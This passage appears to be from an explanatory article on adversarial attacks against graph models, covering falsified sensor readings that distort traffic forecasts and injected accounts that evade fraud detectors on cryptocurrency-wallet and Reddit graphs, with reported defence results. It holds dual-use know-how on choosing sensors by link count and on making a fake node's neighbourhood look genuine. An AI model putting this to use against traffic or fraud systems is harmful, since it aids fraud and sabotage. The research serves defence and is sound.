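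A basic check could catch the largest errors. In one case study, traffic on the target road was moving at about 68 miles per hour, so an error of 76 would mean a negative or implausibly high speed. The attack in that study was subtler, with false readings of about 59 miles per hour that made the undefended model forecast 31. Adversarial training on imitation jams raised the forecast to 54, and VetTraffic raised it to 60.

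These tests give the attacker full knowledge of the model, which makes them harder on a defence than the realistic threat. Attacks computed on a different model still increased the error in every combination Zhang tried, but usually by less. In three of four tests, choosing sensors by their number of links, which anyone can read from a road map, did more damage than choosing them with gradients, although the attacker still used gradients to set the false readings. For this attacker, access to sensors matters more than access to the model, and a defence that assumes clean features offers no protection.

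### New accounts without a history

Bayram and Cordy (2026), in *Feature-Context Consistency*, study attackers who add a node to a graph of cryptocurrency wallets or Reddit users. The attacker controls the new node's features and links but not the existing nodes around it, much as Facebook assumes. Their non-GNN detector, CB-RBM, learns how the features of legitimate nodes relate to the average features of their neighbours, and flags nodes that do not fit the pattern.

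CB-RBM needs no fraud labels, which can arrive days or weeks after the damage. It learns instead from accounts that nobody has reported after a waiting period. This reference set needs to be clean, but undetected fraud can contaminate it. When fraudulent accounts made up as much as 10% of the set, CB-RBM caught only 39.0% of attackers who linked to popular wallets, compared with 96.8% in the main test.

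Without contamination, CB-RBM achieved an AUC of at least 0.97 against four attacks that use no gradients. Two were easy to detect because they gave the new node a random neighbourhood. The hardest to detect linked the new node to the ten legitimate nodes with the most links. Bayram and Cordy then gradually made the neighbourhood look more genuine, and detection fell below 50% when the convincing part of it exceeded about 56% for wallets and 58% for Reddit users.

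How easily an attacker can get such links depends on the platform. On Facebook, the other user has to accept a friend request, and an account with many rejected requests looks suspicious. Anyone can send a payment to a cryptocurrency wallet without the owner's consent, so links to popular wallets may cost little more than the transaction fee. An attack budget of a given number of links can therefore be hard to reach on one platform and easy to reach on another.

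Bayram and Cordy also tested an attacker with full access to the detector. They started from real fraudulent nodes and used PGD to change both the features and the neighbourhood average. As the maximum change allowed to any value rose from 0.01 to 0.5, the AUC on XBlock, the wallet graph, fell from 0.90 to 0.66. On Reddit it fell to 0.07, below the 0.5 of random guessing, so the detector nearly always ranked honest users as more suspicious than attackers.

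This is a stress test rather than a forecast of real losses. The attacker has the detector's gradients and can adjust the neighbourhood average directly, although the main threat model gives them no control over existing neighbours. A real attacker would have to find accounts whose features produced the required average, and persuade or pay their owners to connect.
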